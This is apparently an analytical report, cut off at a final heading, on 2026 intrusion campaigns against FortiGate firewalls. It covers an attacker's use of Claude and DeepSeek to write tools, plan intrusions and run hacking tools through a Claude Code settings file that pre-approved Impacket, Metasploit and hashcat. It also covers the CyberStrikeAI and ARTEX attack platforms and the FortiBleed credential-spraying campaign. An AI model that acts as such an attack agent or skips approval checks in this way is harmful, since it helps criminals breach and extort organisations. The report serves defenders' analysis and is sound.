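AWS also called the intrusions "shallow", which makes sense as a description of how the attacker coped with resistance. The attacker could take everything with ordinary tools when a stolen or guessed password opened the way to a domain controller, but usually stopped when the next step required adapting an exploit. The damage was still severe for several organisations, where AWS found that the attacker had taken the complete password databases.

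The assessment is limited because it rests mainly on the attacker's own notes. Nobody has published how many networks the attacker tried to penetrate in depth or how many of those attempts failed, so it is unclear how often patching or a closed port stopped the attacker. The notes record that the same person or group failed repeatedly against maintained systems and succeeded where passwords were weak or reused, as one would expect from the skill level Amazon assigned.

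The faster of SentinelOne's two intruders logged in to the servers as domain administrator, installed legitimate remote-control software and hid it from the list of installed programs, disguised malware as parts of a Java application, and copied the password database from a snapshot of a domain controller. Amazon didn't report anything as elaborate from its attacker. But both attackers started in much the same way, with a firewall's configuration file and the passwords in it, and up to that point greater skill gave little advantage. SentinelOne wrote that defenders detected and stopped each of its cases while the intruder was spreading through the network, although in this case the intruder had probably already taken the password database out of the network.

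## What the attacker used AI for

The attacker used language models at every stage of the campaign, mostly to produce text and code that the attacker or an ordinary program then acted on. AWS listed four uses: developing tools, planning attacks, generating commands and writing reports. Cyber and Ramen examined the open server and found that the attacker had also set up an AI agent to run hacking tools itself.

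| Use | What the model produced | Who or what acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tools | Scripts and programs | The attacker started them, and they then ran without a model |
| Planning attacks | Ranked steps for a particular network | Probably the attacker, though custom software may have acted on some answers |
| Advising during an intrusion | Next steps inside a victim's network | The attacker |
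| Running tools | Commands | The AI agent, for tools the attacker had approved in advance |
| Writing reports | Summaries of weaknesses and progress | Nobody, until the attacker read them |

### Writing the tools

Much of the evidence of AI use is code. Besides the reconnaissance program, AWS found scripts in several programming languages that read stolen configuration files, extracted passwords, opened VPN connections, organised mass scans and displayed the results on dashboards. The reconnaissance program existed in both Python and Go. The attacker may have had both versions because a model can quickly do the tedious work of rewriting a program in a second language.

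The attacker, not the model, had to save and start each script. After that, the script ran like any other program, so it would have kept working even if the AI companies had closed the attacker's accounts. Nick Harris, the security chief whom Williams interviewed, described the result as "standard automation via custom tooling" and not as an AI-generated attack.

AWS concluded that a model had helped write the reconnaissance program from several features of its source code:

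- comments that only repeat the name of the function they describe, as if a function called "scan network" carried the note "scans the network";
- a simple design, with more effort spent on how things look than on what the program does;
- fragile reading of JSON, a common format for structured data, by searching the text for expected phrases instead of using a proper JSON reader;
- pieces of code that stand in for functions the programming language already has, with empty placeholders where the documentation should be.

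Most of these signs are weak on their own. Beginners also write comments that state the obvious, and programmers of any ability may search for a phrase instead of parsing the data properly when they are in a hurry. The empty placeholders are stronger evidence, because a person has little reason to leave room for documentation in code that nobody else will read. The attention to formatting also suggests a model, which can produce a neat table of results with no extra effort from the user.

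AWS did not publish the code or say how often judgements based on coding style are wrong, so outsiders cannot check how many human programmers would show the same habits. The conclusion that the attacker used AI is still safe, because the server also held saved sessions with the AI services.

AWS called these signs typical of AI-generated code that the user has not refined much. An attacker who tidied the code would remove most of them, so their absence from another attacker's tools would not show that a person wrote those tools. The signs also do not show which model wrote the code or how much of it a person changed afterwards.

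### Plans, advice and reports

According to AWS, the plans on the server gave step-by-step instructions with expected success rates, time estimates and task trees, which break a goal into smaller steps and rank them. Williams said the models' instructions covered how to become a domain administrator, where to look for passwords on a domain controller, how to identify an organisation's IT staff and how to spread to other machines. IT staff are useful targets because their accounts often have wide access.

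The estimated success rates were probably unreliable. A model has hardly any basis for estimating them from a scan of one network, unless the attacker also gave it the results of earlier attempts. AWS did not compare the estimates with the actual results.

The plans also cited academic research on AI agents for hacking. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker follows the field, but a model may have added the references without the attacker having read them. AWS did not name the works, though much research on the subject already existed. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), for example, reviewed how researchers and companies had adopted language models for penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses.

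In one case that AWS found, the attacker was inside an organisation's network but could not get into some of its systems with the tools at hand. The attacker gave a model the network's complete internal layout, including the names and addresses of machines, the services they ran and logins the attacker had confirmed, and asked for a step-by-step plan to compromise more systems. AWS did not report whether the attacker tried the plan or whether it worked.

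A person wrote that request and would have had to act on the answer. The request also sent the victim's working passwords and a map of its network to an AI provider, a second place outside the victim's control.

AWS described only one such instance, but the attacker probably shared victims' data with the models much more often. Computing reported that the attacker's custom software fed stolen network maps, credentials and routing data into AI models to obtain attack plans, so the sharing was built into the software. The case AWS singled out may have been unusual only because the information was so complete or because the attacker made the request by hand.

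The attacker also used AI to write reports. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide* (2026) describes a vulnerability assessment from the server that lists a model's findings and its suggested next steps in order of priority, such as gaining higher privileges on the network. Professional penetration testers write similar documents for their clients. The attacker had access to more networks than one person could easily remember and may have needed the reports to keep track of them. If the attacker planned to sell the access, a buyer would also have wanted a description of it.

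These reports are weaker evidence than notes the attacker wrote personally, because a model can list a weakness that does not exist and an attacker with limited skills may not notice. An assessment on the server therefore shows the model's description of a network, which may be wrong.

### The two AI services and how researchers identified them

According to AWS, the attacker used the main AI provider to develop tools, plan attacks and help with general tasks, and the second to get extra plans for particular networks. The request containing the victim's full network layout fits the second provider's role, and AWS described the request right after that role, but it did not say which provider received the request.

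Cimpanu credited Ctrl-Alt-Int3l and Cyber and Ramen with naming Claude and DeepSeek, but did not say whether the two sources worked independently or examined the same files. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists Cyber and Ramen's post under the title *LLMs in the Kill Chain*.

The evidence that the attacker used Claude is strong. The folders labelled "claude" contained prompts and outputs, and CyberInsider also reported a ".claude" settings file, which belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Someone who wanted to fake the use of Claude would have had to invent the prompts, outputs and settings as well as mislabelling the folders.

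There is less published evidence about the attacker's use of DeepSeek. It consists of the logs that Computing mentioned, which also pointed to other, unnamed commercial providers. Because other companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, a log entry may identify the model without identifying the company that supplied it to the attacker and could have cut off access.

Press accounts agree that the attacker used Claude for vulnerability assessments and for running tools, but they differ on how the attacker used DeepSeek. Cyber Security News wrote that DeepSeek turned reconnaissance data into attack plans. According to Cimpanu, the attacker used it to write scripts for reconnaissance and for extracting the firewalls' configurations. The attacker could have used it for both. If the attacker used it mainly for planning, DeepSeek would match Amazon's description of the second provider,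 and Claude would match that of the main one. This is a reasonable guess, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

### From HexStrike to a custom system

In December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a publicly available MCP tool that connects language models to hacking software. (It is a different program from CyberStrikeAI, which Team Cymru found on one of the attacker's machines.) Williams reported that within eight weeks the attacker had moved to a custom system. Its two main parts were CHECKER2, which connected to victims' networks and mapped them, and ARXON, which passed the results to language models.

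CHECKER2 could work on many networks in parallel because it ran its jobs in containers, which are isolated environments that keep programs on the same computer from interfering with one another. It repeated the same routine for each target, and none of the accounts describes a model making decisions at this stage.

ARXON, an MCP server written in Python, used DeepSeek and Claude to assess a network's weaknesses, rank targets and plan attacks. According to Ampcus Cyber, it also kept a "persistent knowledge base of targets". Language models do not normally retain information between sessions, so without such a store the attacker would have had to supply a network's details again for each new request.

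Accounts differ on what happened to the plans after ARXON received them. Williams called the system fully automated and explained that an MCP server uses a model's output to direct other tools. Codex Consulting Group's *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Across 55 Countries* (2026), a summary of press reports, claims that ARXON used scripts to modify victims' infrastructure. Cyber Security News described a more limited system, in which the models returned steps for exploiting a network. Under that description, a person could still have decided whether to carry out the steps.

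The known results suggest that a person usually carried out the plans. CHECKER2's log lists 2,516 targets, but published accounts identify only three deep intrusions. There may have been others, but software that could carry out its own plans on thousands of networks should have produced many more, unless most of the VPN connections failed or the plans rarely worked.

Eight weeks is a short time for someone of low to medium skill to build a system like ARXON, but how much of it was new is unclear. HexStrike is open source, so the attacker or a model could have used its code as a template, and none of the accounts compares the two programs.

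The eight weeks seem to end with the discovery of the server in early February, and no account gives the date when ARXON first worked. The break-ins that Amazon counted began on 11 January, so the attacker may have carried out the first ones without ARXON.

### The file that approved tools in advance

The best evidence that an AI agent acted without supervision is the settings file for Claude Code. Such an agent normally needs the user's approval before running a command that could change something. The user can approve certain commands in advance, and programmers often do so to avoid confirming the same harmless step dozens of times a day.

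According to CyberInsider, this attacker's file approved three sets of hacking tools. Tools from Impacket, a collection of programs for working with Windows network protocols, could extract password hashes and run commands on remote machines. The file also approved modules from Metasploit, a framework for exploiting known flaws, and hashcat, which cracks password hashes. The approvals included login details for a Windows domain.

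The file shows that the attacker was willing to let the agent use these tools without checking every command. The login details suggest that the attacker already had access to a particular organisation and was directing the agent at it. An agent used this way has less autonomy than one that picks its own victims and finds its own way in.

The entries may simply be saved approvals. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can approve the command and tell the program not to ask about it again, and the program then saves the approval in a settings file. An entry containing a specific login could easily have come about this way. If so, a person had the chance to read the command before the agent first ran it. None of the press accounts explains whether the attacker wrote the entries beforehand or added them while working.

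The file also records that the agent had permission to run the tools, which does not prove that it ever ran them. Cyber Security News wrote that the system used Claude to run them autonomously once inside a network. Williams and Codex Consulting Group wrote more cautiously that the attacker had configured the agent to work this way in some cases. These accounts all draw on Cyber and Ramen's research, so they do not confirm one another.

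AWS almost certainly examined the same server, but did not mention an agent running tools. It listed command generation among the attacker's uses of AI, but did not say whether a person or an agent ran the commands. AWS may have left the agent out to keep its report short or because it thought the agent was unimportant. Most likely, the agent ran some tools in a few networks after a person had chosen the network and supplied the logins.

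A later attack divided the work in a similar way on a larger scale. The DFIR Report found that the attacker behind the Bissa scanner used Claude Code and a second AI agent, OpenClaw, to support and coordinate the operation. Automated software scanned millions of targets for a single flaw and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. A person sorted through the access gained and checked the stolen data.

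### Where the help ran out

AWS found that the models gave the attacker technically accurate commands, but that the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan. A plan based on a scan depends on the scan being right and each step working, so one failed step could make all the remaining ones useless.

Moses compared the operation to "an AI-powered assembly line for cybercrime", which also helps to explain its limits, because an assembly line works well when every item is alike. FortiGates have similar login pages and store their settings in a similar format, so a script that works on one will probably work on hundreds. The networks behind them differ much more, so a routine that works in one may fail in another.

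Even with AI, the attacker could not compile exploits (turn their source code into working programs) or find out why one had failed. This is surprising because, by early 2026, language models were good at this kind of work on ordinary software. AWS did not give a reason. Perhaps the attacker could not describe the problem well enough, the models refused to help, or the exploits were too difficult for the models.

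An AI agent should have been more useful than a written plan against these obstacles, because it can run a command, read the error message and try something else, which the attacker lacked the skill to do. If Claude Code had worked through many of these networks by itself, fewer intrusions should have ended at the first unexpected obstacle. The attacker's habit of moving on suggests that the agent was rarely used this way, or that it did little better than the attacker against well-maintained systems.

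## The evidence that the attacker ran CyberStrikeAI

In late January 2026, CyberStrikeAI was almost certainly running on one of the attacker's machines, but nobody has shown that the attacker used it to break into any of the FortiGates. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform that lets a language model direct more than 100 security-testing tools. A developer who goes by Ed1s0nZ first published it on GitHub on 8 November 2025.

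Veloso (2026), in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*, described how a security tester uses CyberStrikeAI. The tester names a target in ordinary language, a language model picks tools, and the platform runs them and returns the results for the model to interpret. The tester then gets a structured report on the target's security. Templates cover the stages from reconnaissance to exploitation, and users can connect any of several language models. HexStrike, which the attacker was using in December, does a similar job.

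### How Team Cymru linked the platform to the attacker

Amazon's report listed two internet addresses and described one of them as infrastructure for scanning and exploitation. Team Cymru looked that address up in its port-scan records. Companies build such records by routinely connecting to ports on machines all over the internet and saving the replies. Many programs reply with a banner, a short text that identifies the software, and the banner at this address was CyberStrikeAI's.

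Team Cymru then searched its NetFlow records and found traffic between the address and FortiGate firewalls. NetFlow records show which addresses communicated through a router, when, through which ports and how much data they exchanged, but not the content.

The banner is good evidence that the attacker had installed the platform. AWS tied the address to the attacker from 11 January to 18 February, and Team Cymru last saw the banner there on 30 January, so someone else is unlikely to have been renting the machine then. It also appears to be the machine where the attacker left files open to anyone. A person this careless about hiding had little reason to set up a false banner, although a program can send one.

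Team Cymru's traffic records independently confirm AWS's report that this machine scanned the internet for FortiGates, but they don't show that it used CyberStrikeAI to do so. NetFlow identifies machines, not the programs running on them, so a simple scanning script on the same machine would have left the same records.

### Whether CyberStrikeAI carried out the break-ins

A banner shows that the software was running and that outsiders could reach it, but not whether the attacker had connected a language model, entered a target or finished a test.

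Team Cymru's scans also place CyberStrikeAI on the attacker's machine for at most 11 of the campaign's 39 days. Team Cymru saw the platform between 20 January and 26 February, but last saw it at the attacker's address on 30 January. The attacker may have used it for longer, because a scan misses software that its owner has shut off from the internet or moved to another machine. However, Team Cymru did not see the platform at Amazon's other address.

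AWS examined the attacker's files but did not mention CyberStrikeAI. It named other openly available tools, including the port scanner gogo and the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, but added "and others", so the omission is only weak evidence that the attacker hardly used CyberStrikeAI. The open server may also have exposed only some of the machine's files.

The attacker's own scripts could find login pages and try common passwords on them, so CyberStrikeAI isn't needed to explain the break-ins. CyberStrikeAI, which chooses among 100 tools, would have been more useful inside a victim's network, where the attacker had to work out what to try next. But the attacker had custom software, ARXON and CHECKER2, for much of that work. ARXON was probably not just a renamed copy of CyberStrikeAI, because ARXON was written in Python and CyberStrikeAI in Go.

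The most likely explanation is that the attacker tried CyberStrikeAI for a while, as they had tried HexStrike. That would fit someone who picked up new tools quickly, since the platform was less than three months old and Team Cymru had seen it at very few addresses. This is still a guess, and records of what the platform did on the machine could disprove it.

Many news reports claimed more than the evidence supported. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* attributed every break-in Amazon had counted to the platform. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) wrote that an "AI-powered attack platform" had compromised the firewalls, which leaves out the attacker. It also described Claude and DeepSeek as integrated into CyberStrikeAI, apparently confusing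 the platform with the attacker's own system.

SC Media made a different mistake by describing "new intrusions" with CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru had reported no new intrusions, only a further detail about the campaign Amazon had already disclosed. CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) more carefully described the platform as "linked to" the attacker.

### The other 20 addresses

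Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. It listed nine in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States, and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. The Swiss address was the attacker's.

Only the Swiss address has a known connection to the campaign, and Amazon is the source for that connection. The other 20 share only the software with it, which anyone could download for free. Some of their users may have been criminals, but others were probably security professionals testing their own systems or developers trying out a new program. At least 11 of the 20 were still running the software between 23 and 26 February, after Amazon published its report and more than three weeks after Team Cymru last saw it at the attacker's address.

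TechNadu nevertheless wrote that the attackers had used all 21 addresses to compromise the firewalls, and linked the addresses to "China-based operational infrastructure". Team Cymru may have added to the confusion by printing the addresses in one list and advising security teams to watch for them. An organisation that finds one of the other 20 addresses in its firewall's logs should investigate the traffic, but the address is not evidence of this attacker.

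### The developer's ties to Chinese state bodies

Team Cymru assessed that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties to the Chinese government", based on two GitHub entries. On 19 December 2025, the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project of Knownsec 404, part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. More than 12,000 internal Knownsec documents had leaked late in 2025, according to The Hacker News. The research company DomainTools studied the leak and described Knownsec as a contractor for China's army and its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

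On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ added a second-level individual prize from the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD) 2024 reward programme to their GitHub profile. The CNNVD collects reports of software flaws under the ministry's oversight. Team Cymru wrote that the reward programme arguably exists so that the state can learn of flaws before the public does.

The award is the stronger evidence, because it suggests that Ed1s0nZ had given something of value to a body the ministry oversees. But the claim comes from the developer's own profile, and an individual prize doesn't show that the developer worked for that body or the ministry. The submission to Knownsec is weaker evidence, because developers promote their tools wherever other specialists will see them, and Team Cymru reported no evidence that Knownsec commissioned CyberStrikeAI, paid for it or used it.

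Ed1s0nZ later removed the award from the profile. Team Cymru took this as an attempt to hide ties to the state, probably to protect the tool's prospects. That is plausible, but a developer whose work had just attracted attention might also have removed it to avoid trouble. Neither Team Cymru nor The Hacker News reported a reply from Ed1s0nZ about the alleged ties, though The Hacker News did quote the developer's claim that everything they shared was "purely for research and learning". The same account had published a ransomware program, which makes the claim less reassuring, although security researchers do write malware to study it.

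Team Cymru also said Chinese state hackers might well adopt the platform. Some later accounts stated its cautious findings more firmly. SC Media reported that the findings linked CyberStrikeAI itself to Chinese state-sponsored operations, and Tech Jacks Solutions described the developer as affiliated with the vulnerability database and the ministry.

The developer's ties don't show who the attacker was, since anyone could download the program. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an assessment by CrowdStrike, an American security company, of a later attacker who targeted South Korean banks. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that this attacker was probably a Chinese speaker, because they had used a Chinese-developed tool and had also written their prompts in Chinese. The prompts are stronger evidence than the tool because the attacker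 wrote them.

### Later attacks with CyberStrikeAI

Stronger evidence of CyberStrikeAI's use in attacks appeared in the autumn of 2026. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes research by the security company TrendAI into an operation that ran the platform with 44 AI agents. In a short period in October, the operation checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, but this figure does not show how many it broke into. Each organisation had a report in the same format with its own evidence log, which TrendAI took as a sign of an automated process. TrendAI could not identify the models involved.

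India's computer emergency response team warned the same month that a group called Crafty Falcon was using several AI tools, including CyberStrikeAI, against financial and cryptocurrency organisations. In November, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the intruders used CyberStrikeAI after gaining entry and went from reconnaissance to full control of a Windows domain. Nobody has published a comparable account of what the platform did inside victims' networks in the FortiGate campaign.

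By then ThreatBook, a security company with offices in Beijing, Singapore and Hong Kong, had bought the platform. Its *News Releases* date the purchase to 30 September 2026. Veloso reported that ThreatBook promised to keep the free version and add controls against misuse, and that by the company's own count the platform was already running in more than 2,300 networks.

Eight weeks later, on 26 November, ThreatBook withdrew the free version from GitHub, saying that attackers were increasingly using such tools. It kept a closed edition for companies whose identity it has verified. ThreatBook benefits commercially from the withdrawal because the free version competed with its own product, but attackers were in fact misusing such tools.

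Other users had copied the code before it was withdrawn. The Hacker News counted more than 1,300 forks, which are copies that users can change and publish, and some remained online. Anyone with a copy of the open-source code could also have deleted the controls ThreatBook had promised.

### ARTEX and the spread of similar platforms

ARTEX, an open-source platform similar to CyberStrikeAI, became much more widely used. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, five months after the FortiGate campaign ended, so the attacker cannot have used it then. On 13 November the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

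The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX as a platform that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands, which specialised AI agents then carry out. It needs little human involvement after the goal is set. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. On the attackers' installations that researchers examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models. In some intrusions, less than three hours passed between choosing a target and gaining privileged access.

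Many of the entry methods had also been used in the FortiGate campaign. The FBI listed weak administrator passwords, stolen VPN configurations and leaked credentials, along with many software flaws. It also reported that security software had blocked attempts to reach domain controllers with stolen hashes and login tickets, so ordinary defences could still stop some of the agents' automated attacks.

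Victim counts need the same care here as in Amazon's case, because a platform that can attack hundreds of targets at once may still fail against most of them. The FBI wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream organisations' accounts. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives that figure as the number of customer environments the attackers tried to enter, and adds that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 as compromised. It also reports that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

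Counts of installations are also a poor measure of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors the internet for threats, found more than 4,200 servers running platforms of this kind on 23 November. ARTEX accounted for 87% of them and CyberStrikeAI for 6%, or about 250. That is roughly 12 times the number of CyberStrikeAI addresses Team Cymru saw in January and February, though the two organisations may have searched in different ways. Many of the servers may belong to legitimate testers, according to the article.

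Both developers had told users to test only systems they were authorised to test, but this did not stop criminals. The argument for publishing such platforms is that defenders need them too. ThreatBook's chief executive, Xue Feng, told Veloso that these capabilities should not belong only to criminals and state hackers. A small organisation that can't afford professional testers is worse off when a free tool disappears. By November, ThreatBook had changed its position and wanted only security teams to have the most advanced attack tools.

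Withdrawing a platform after attackers have adopted it seems to achieve little. Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a month later the security company Check Point could still reach 1,608 ARTEX control panels over the internet, and that Shadowserver's figures for 23 November imply more than 3,600 servers. The two companies may not have counted the same thing, so the difference does not prove that ARTEX was still spreading, but many servers were still running it.

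## FortiBleed, the larger campaign against the same firewalls

FortiBleed is a campaign against FortiGates that came to light in June 2026, four months after Amazon's report, and was still under way in October. Its operators collected working logins for tens of thousands of FortiGates in 194 countries, mainly by trying passwords that had leaked earlier or that many firewalls shared. The security company CloudSEK (2026) pointed out that FortiBleed is not a software flaw, despite its name.

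The researcher Volodymyr Diachenko found the campaign because its operators, like the attacker Amazon reported, had left a server open to anyone. CloudSEK counted 319 files on it. SpyCloud, which tracks stolen passwords, obtained a copy of the data and described three main servers: one for guessing passwords, one for cracking hashes, and one for writing code and entering victims' networks. *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, traces more than 250 further servers.

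### How stolen passwords led to more stolen passwords

The operators scanned the internet, discarded addresses that were not FortiGates, and tried lists of usernames and passwords on the rest. They targeted the logins of both VPN users and administrators. SOCRadar found 16 lists built around common FortiGate administrator usernames.

With an administrator's login, the operators could record the traffic passing through a firewall, which may include much of an organisation's internal traffic. They used a FortiGate diagnostic function that records traffic so that administrators can trace faults. They controlled the function with a custom program, FortigateSniffer, so they did not need to install malware on the firewall. The program picked out logins to email, databases, Windows networks and other services.

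Some older services send passwords in readable form, which the operators could use at once. Others send hashes, which the operators cracked on graphics processors rented by the hour. CloudSEK found a log of six rented machines with 36 processors between them. With the recovered passwords, the operators logged in to Active Directory and file servers inside the same network. According to SOCRadar's *FortiBleed*, they also fed the new passwords back into the scanner to reach more firewalls.

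The attackers sometimes did not need a password. FortigateSniffer also captured session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in to a website, and anyone with a valid cookie can take over the session. SOCRadar counted more than 2,051 scripts for doing this.

The operators also took configuration files, as had the attacker Amazon described. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *An update on FortiBleed* that every victim he had helped had its configuration file stolen within the previous month.

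SOCRadar put the total at more than 110 million stolen credentials. About 89 million were login tokens for MySQL databases, and another 14.8 million were records from RADIUS, a system for checking logins centrally. Software often logs in to a database many times a day, so a single account could produce thousands of entries, and the total is not a count of people or of different passwords.

### The 1.17 billion combinations

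SpyCloud found a log from the program that paired firewalls with passwords. It had 320,777 hosts and 3,639 credentials, each a username with a password, and it matched every host with every credential:

320,777 × 3,639 = 1,167,307,503

The complete list contained about 1.17 billion combinations, but the log does not show that the operators tried them all. Paganini (2026), in *FortiBleed Exposes Global Credential-Spraying Operation*, gave the total as 1.16 billion, apparently by truncating the number instead of rounding it.

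The list meant up to 3,639 login attempts per firewall. That is a lot for password spraying, and an administrator who checked the logs should have noticed it. SpyCloud found that the operators had tested some addresses tens of thousands of times without the devices refusing connections.

SOCRadar reported that a run against FortiGate VPN logins ended on 14 June with 7,187 valid sessions. If that run used the whole list and each session was on a different firewall, the operators got into about 2.2% of the hosts and succeeded once for every 162,000 combinations. Even that low rate is enough for criminals whose software does the guessing. The same approach failed almost completely against Microsoft database servers, where SpyCloud counted two successes in about 2.1 billion attempts on 163,650 servers.

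### What the published figures count

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 430,000 | FortiGates the operators targeted | SOCRadar |
| 73,932 | Login addresses in one exported list of working FortiGate credentials | SpyCloud |
| 86,644 | Devices with working credentials in the data SOCRadar collected | SOCRadar |
| 918 | Organisations from whose internal networks the operators had captured login traffic | CloudSEK |
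| 148 | Organisations where the operators had also cracked hashes and verified the logins | CloudSEK |
| 12 | Organisations the operators' own records marked as encrypted | SOCRadar |

The figures 73,932 and 86,644 are counts of much the same thing. SOCRadar's count, which rose from 80,553 in its first report to 86,644, is higher probably because it had found more of the operators' servers. Beaumont examined the data and thought it was genuine, according to ITPro's *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices*. Both totals may still be somewhat too high, since CloudSEK found other manufacturers' equipment mixed in with the FortiGates in the raw file.

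SpyCloud described the 73,932 as roughly half of all FortiGates exposed to the internet. That would put the total at about 148,000, but the operators' spraying list had more than twice as many hosts. The list may contain the same firewall under several addresses, or the estimate may use a narrower definition of exposure. The share of FortiGates affected therefore remains uncertain.

Another common figure is 21,632 domains. According to SpyCloud, the operators took each domain from the email address registered to the device. CloudSEK noted that this address often belongs to a reseller or service provider, and that Fortinet does not check it. The figure is therefore not a count of breached companies. By CloudSEK's count, the operators had captured internal traffic from only 918 organisations, about 4% of the number of domains.

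Beaumont accepted that only about a thousand organisations had definitely suffered an internal compromise, but thought CloudSEK was playing down the rest. The operators had logged in to tens of thousands of firewalls, exported their configurations and cracked the passwords. His objection is fair, because an organisation whose passwords are for sale has a serious problem even if nobody has used them yet. CloudSEK's figure of 918 also dates from June, and the campaign continued for months.

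The figure of 12 comes from a spreadsheet that SOCRadar found on another of the operators' machines and described in *FortiBleed Unmasked*. The spreadsheet covered about 11,250 FortiGate login pages. SOCRadar counted 409 where the group had gained administrator access and 354 where it had gone on to control the Windows domain.

If the figure of 354 is right, 87% of the administrator logins led to complete control, which seems very high. The group used the label "golden" for targets where it had VPN access and had identified a route to a domain administrator's account. If SOCRadar included these, some of the 354 were ready for an attack that had not yet happened. The count of 12 encrypted organisations is firmer, but it is a minimum, because other criminals could buy the same access and would not have recorded their victims in this spreadsheet.

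Official figures do little to confirm the count independently. CISA's June alert referred readers to press and company accounts of it, and a September alert by the US Coast Guard and the FBI repeated CISA's estimate of 74,000.

### Where the passwords came from

Fortinet said the operators had not exploited a new flaw. The company believes they reused credentials from two earlier incidents and guessed weak passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication (Sawyer, 2026). Cyber Security News' *FortiBleed* attributes this analysis to Fortinet's Carl Windsor.

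Software flaws may still have contributed. OffSeq's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* identifies the earlier incidents as attacks through login-bypass flaws, the same ones other attackers were exploiting the previous winter. An intruder could have used them to steal a password, which would have kept working after the owner installed the update.

Beaumont wrote that Fortinet's explanation was untrue or at least "not the full story". Victims' logs showed recent exports of configuration files, so the operators had fresh data as well as old leaks. He did not know how they had logged in, but thought they had most likely used old flaws or accounts left by earlier intruders. Fortinet was mainly explaining the logins, while Beaumont's logs showed what happened afterward, so the two disagree less than his wording suggests.

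CloudSEK found that a few passwords recurred across dozens of unrelated organisations. It attributed this to telecom companies that manage many customers' firewalls with shared logins. Beaumont's more worrying explanation was that a ransomware group had created hidden accounts on many FortiGates some time ago, all with the same passwords. Both explanations could be true for different firewalls.

### SantaAd, Lynx and INC

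SpyCloud thought the operators were probably an initial access broker, likely SantaAd, a Russian-speaking seller on the criminal forum Exploit. On 12 June, SantaAd opened an auction for access to nearly 7,000 Fortinet devices, with a starting price of $25,000. On 17 June, after the security company Hudson Rock published a post about FortiBleed, SantaAd linked to the post and raised the starting price to $60,000.

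The link is weak evidence, since any seller of Fortinet logins would profit from the publicity. The timing of the auction is better evidence, because SantaAd was offering the access five days before Hudson Rock's post. The number of devices is also close to the 7,187 valid sessions that the operators' software recorded on 14 June, though this may be a coincidence.

SOCRadar attributed FortiBleed with high confidence to Lynx and INC, two related ransomware operations that supply software to the affiliates who carry out the attacks. It had found a Windows machine that an affiliate known as TOXMAN had used to open both operations' control panels for negotiating ransoms and to connect to a central FortiBleed server. Three of the five victims in a separate INC directory also appeared in FortiBleed's files.

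This is much stronger evidence than an auction post. It shows that an affiliate worked inside FortiBleed's infrastructure, but not that the people who run Lynx or INC planned the campaign. SantaAd could be a partner of the group, one of its members under another name, or a reseller. According to SOCRadar, TOXMAN used the name Greenprawn100 on Exploit, and nobody has published evidence connecting that account to SantaAd.

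In an advisory issued on 6 October, the FBI and Secret Service wrote that brokers were offering the access to affiliates of two ransomware operations, INC/Lynx and Payload, and that attackers were still scanning for FortiGates with stolen credentials (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*). The agencies took their total of 86,644 devices from SOCRadar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI and Secret Service Warn of FortiBleed Lockout Threat*.

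The advisory also warned that victims could lose control of their firewalls. According to Help Net Security's *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* (2026), the intruders created new accounts and sometimes deleted the existing ones or changed their passwords. Victims who are locked out have to do more to recover than install updates and reset passwords.

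CloudSEK doubted that the operators were Russian, because many of their password lists were titled with Persian or Arabic given names. The titles may only show whose passwords the operators were trying to guess. SpyCloud found Russian throughout the tools' menus, prompts and comments, which is better evidence of the language the operators worked in.

FortigateSniffer normally ran from 07:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, which SOCRadar took as a sign of both the victims' business hours and the operators' own. That is 09:30 to 20:30 in India, the country with the most affected devices, but midnight to 11:00 on the US east coast in summer. The schedule fits a Moscow working day, but it could also fit a group mainly interested in Asian victims.

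The September alert from the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI, *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), also connects FortiBleed with state hackers who were exploiting flaws in FortiGates at ports and on ships. The alert seems to use the name for a wider set of attacks than the researchers did, so it is not good evidence that a state ran the credential theft.

### The AI that FortiBleed's operators used

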